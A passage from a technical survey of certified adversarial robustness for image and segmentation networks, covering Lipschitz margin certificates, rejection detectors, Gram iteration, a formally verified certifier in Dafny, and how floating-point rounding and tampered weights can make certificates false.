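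Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper inequality that involves both margins. Let $q$ be the gap between the two highest scores at an input, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores. Between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, the original class goes from leading the new one by at least $q(x)$ to trailing it by at least $q(\hat{x})$. The gap between these two classes can change by at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, so

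$$q(x) + q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The defender never sees $x$ and can only assume that $q(x) \ge 0$, which gives the simple rule again. On SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, this test rejected 31.5% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, while a rule based on SortNet's own certified radii rejected 59.0%. The two rules are identical when they use the same constant, so the difference probably comes from how the radii were computed.

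No useful global constant is available for ordinary pretrained classifiers, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one. They run a ten-step attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ from the received input and use the resulting change in margin. In the simpler of their two detectors, this estimate cancels out of the decision rule, and the detector refuses the input exactly when the ten-step attack changes the prediction. If the input came from a successful attack, the original is within reach of the detector's attack and has a different prediction. The detector misses such an input only if its own attack finds no point with a different prediction.

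The simpler detector rejected all the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of clean images it also rejected.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ ($\ell_2$) | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 74.8 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 14.0 |

These refusals are hard to avoid because the detector can't distinguish a clean image with a boundary point within $\varepsilon$ from an attacked one. The detector refuses fragile predictions but doesn't make the classifier more robust. Adversarial training does, and it reduced the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the second detector refused at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ from 93.6% to 32.2%.

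An attacker who knew about the simpler detector and sought wrong predictions with large margins got past it in at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10. This is experimental evidence and doesn't guarantee that other attacks would fail. Zhang and colleagues also report that 76% of the CIFAR-10 attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ were both refused and "certified". Checking their condition for certification requires the original clean input, which researchers have in a test but a deployed system does not.

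### Certificates for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to each pixel of an image. Every pixel has its own scores and so its own certificate, but an attacker must use one perturbation for the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses this constraint to bound how many pixels can change class at once.

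If pixel $i$ has certificate $R_i$, changing its class requires changing its scores by a length of at least $L R_i$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the whole output by at most $L\varepsilon$. The scores of different pixels are separate coordinates, so their squared changes add up, and the pixels that change class must satisfy

$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by certificate and adds up the squared certificates, smallest first, until the sum would exceed $\varepsilon^2$. Suppose four pixels have certificates 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and $\varepsilon = 0.22$. Three of them could change individually, but their squared certificates sum to 0.06, which exceeds $0.22^2 \approx 0.048$, so at most two can change together.

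When the program bounds accuracy, it assigns a certificate of zero to pixels that are already misclassified. At run time the correct labels are unknown, so it instead bounds the share of pixels that keep their original prediction.

The table compares this method with randomized smoothing on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to stay correct.

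| $\ell_2$ radius | Method | Evaluations per image | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Randomized smoothing | 80 | 83.1 | 62 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | Randomized smoothing | 120 | 84.8 | 63 |

Smoothing gave better certificates but took about 600 times as long. With only 60 evaluations per image, its certified accuracy fell to 53.5% at the smaller radius and 38.9% at the larger. The smoothing figures cover 100 images, and the Lipschitz figures cover the full test set.

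A radius of 0.1 is tiny for images of this size. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all the colour values, changes each by about 0.014 gray levels.

Massena and colleagues also tested a network that finds polyps in endoscopy images. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that an attack can make the network miss at most about 61% of polyp pixels. The bound is pessimistic because it allows any output change of length up to $L\varepsilon$, including many that no perturbed image could produce.

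### Other distances, such as edits to text

Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance between inputs, so the idea is not limited to images. For text, a natural distance is the number of edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions). If one edit can lower the gap between two scores by at most 0.3, a gap of 1 certifies the prediction against any three edits. Proving a small limit per edit is difficult because networks represent words as vectors, and one substitution can replace a whole vector.

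### Computing the constant from above or below

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is inaccurate. The usual bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms, which power iteration, also called the *power method*, estimates. For a layer with weight matrix $M$, it starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly multiplies it by $M^\top M$, and returns $\|Mv\|_2/\|v\|_2$. This ratio can't exceed the spectral norm, which is the most that $M$ stretches any vector, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

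*Gram iteration* approaches the norm from above. It replaces $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this $n$ times to get $M_n$. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

$$\|M\|_2 \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

For example, take the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, whose spectral norm is 1, and start the power method at $(1, 1)$.

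| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |

Both results are close to 1 after three steps, but only Gram iteration gives a valid certificate. In a network with eight such layers, the power method's small errors would multiply and make the radius about 19% too large. Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, but it only has to run once, after training.

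### A verified certifier and the bugs it exposed

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs about a program's code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the radius gets a different prediction. The program uses Gram iteration, rounds its square roots up and calculates with exact fractions. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

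The verified program certified almost as many images as GloRo's unverified code. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of images at a radius of 0.3, while GloRo's code certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images was at most 1.72 points higher. Computing the constants was slow, taking 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

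Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the GloRo code, the most serious of which was in the power method. After each step, the code divided the vector by its length to rescale it to length one, but first added $10^{-9}$ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with small weights, the length can be far below $10^{-9}$, so each rescaling leaves the vector much shorter than one and the final estimate is much too small.

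To exploit this, they took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This left the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant essentially the same. The GloRo code still certified 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone could use this method to publish a fragile model that the standard tool would certify as robust.

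Another flaw was that the code certified a prediction at every radius when all of the network's scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker with access to the weights can find these inputs by gradient descent.

The last flaw was rounding. With weights near $10^{-38}$, the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point numbers, the computed Lipschitz constant was exactly 0, so the code again certified everything. Tobler and colleagues conclude that the GloRo code is adequate for training but that safety-critical systems should use a verified certifier on the trained network.

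### When the network itself rounds

Even the verified certifier assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so they round after each operation. A rounded score can jump by a small fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether floating-point execution can make the verified certificates false. For each of three ordinary networks, a search near the decision boundary found 30 false certificates, but only at radii of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search over ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii found none.

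Murray found false certificates at standard radii after tampering with the networks. In the MNIST network, Murray added one million to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the network's signal before the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another valid image within the radius that got a different prediction. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

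The remedy is to demand a larger score gap. Let $\hat{m}(x)$ be the computed gap between the predicted class and a rival, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the exact gap. Suppose rounding changes the gap by at most $E_{\text{centre}}$ at $x$, and by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$ at any input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The exact gap at $x$ is then at least $\hat{m}(x) - E_{\text{centre}}$. Moving to another input $x'$ within the radius lowers it by at most $L\varepsilon$, and rounding at $x'$ lowers it by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$ more. The prediction is therefore safe if, for every rival,

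$$\hat{m}(x) > L\varepsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}.$$

Murray bounds the rounding errors layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds its own error, proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the number format. If the network can also run in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, comparing the two runs gives tighter bounds.

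The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example.

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

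The new condition rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. It loses many points on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the allowance $L\varepsilon$ depends only on the radius. The norm of a typical CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times the radius. For a dataset of handwritten characters, the ratio was 35, and a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 points.

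The new method also cuts the preparation for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to about 20 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven bound on the rounding error. A computer has checked the proofs, but not the Python program that implements them.

The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic because its bound on rounding error is too large. The relative error bound for a sum of $n$ products is roughly $n$ times the format's rounding unit. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.02% in 32-bit arithmetic but more than 100% in 16-bit. The theory also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately, which specialized AI chips may not do. Murray tested only fully connected networks. The certified accuracies of the far larger networks in the previous section still assume exact arithmetic.
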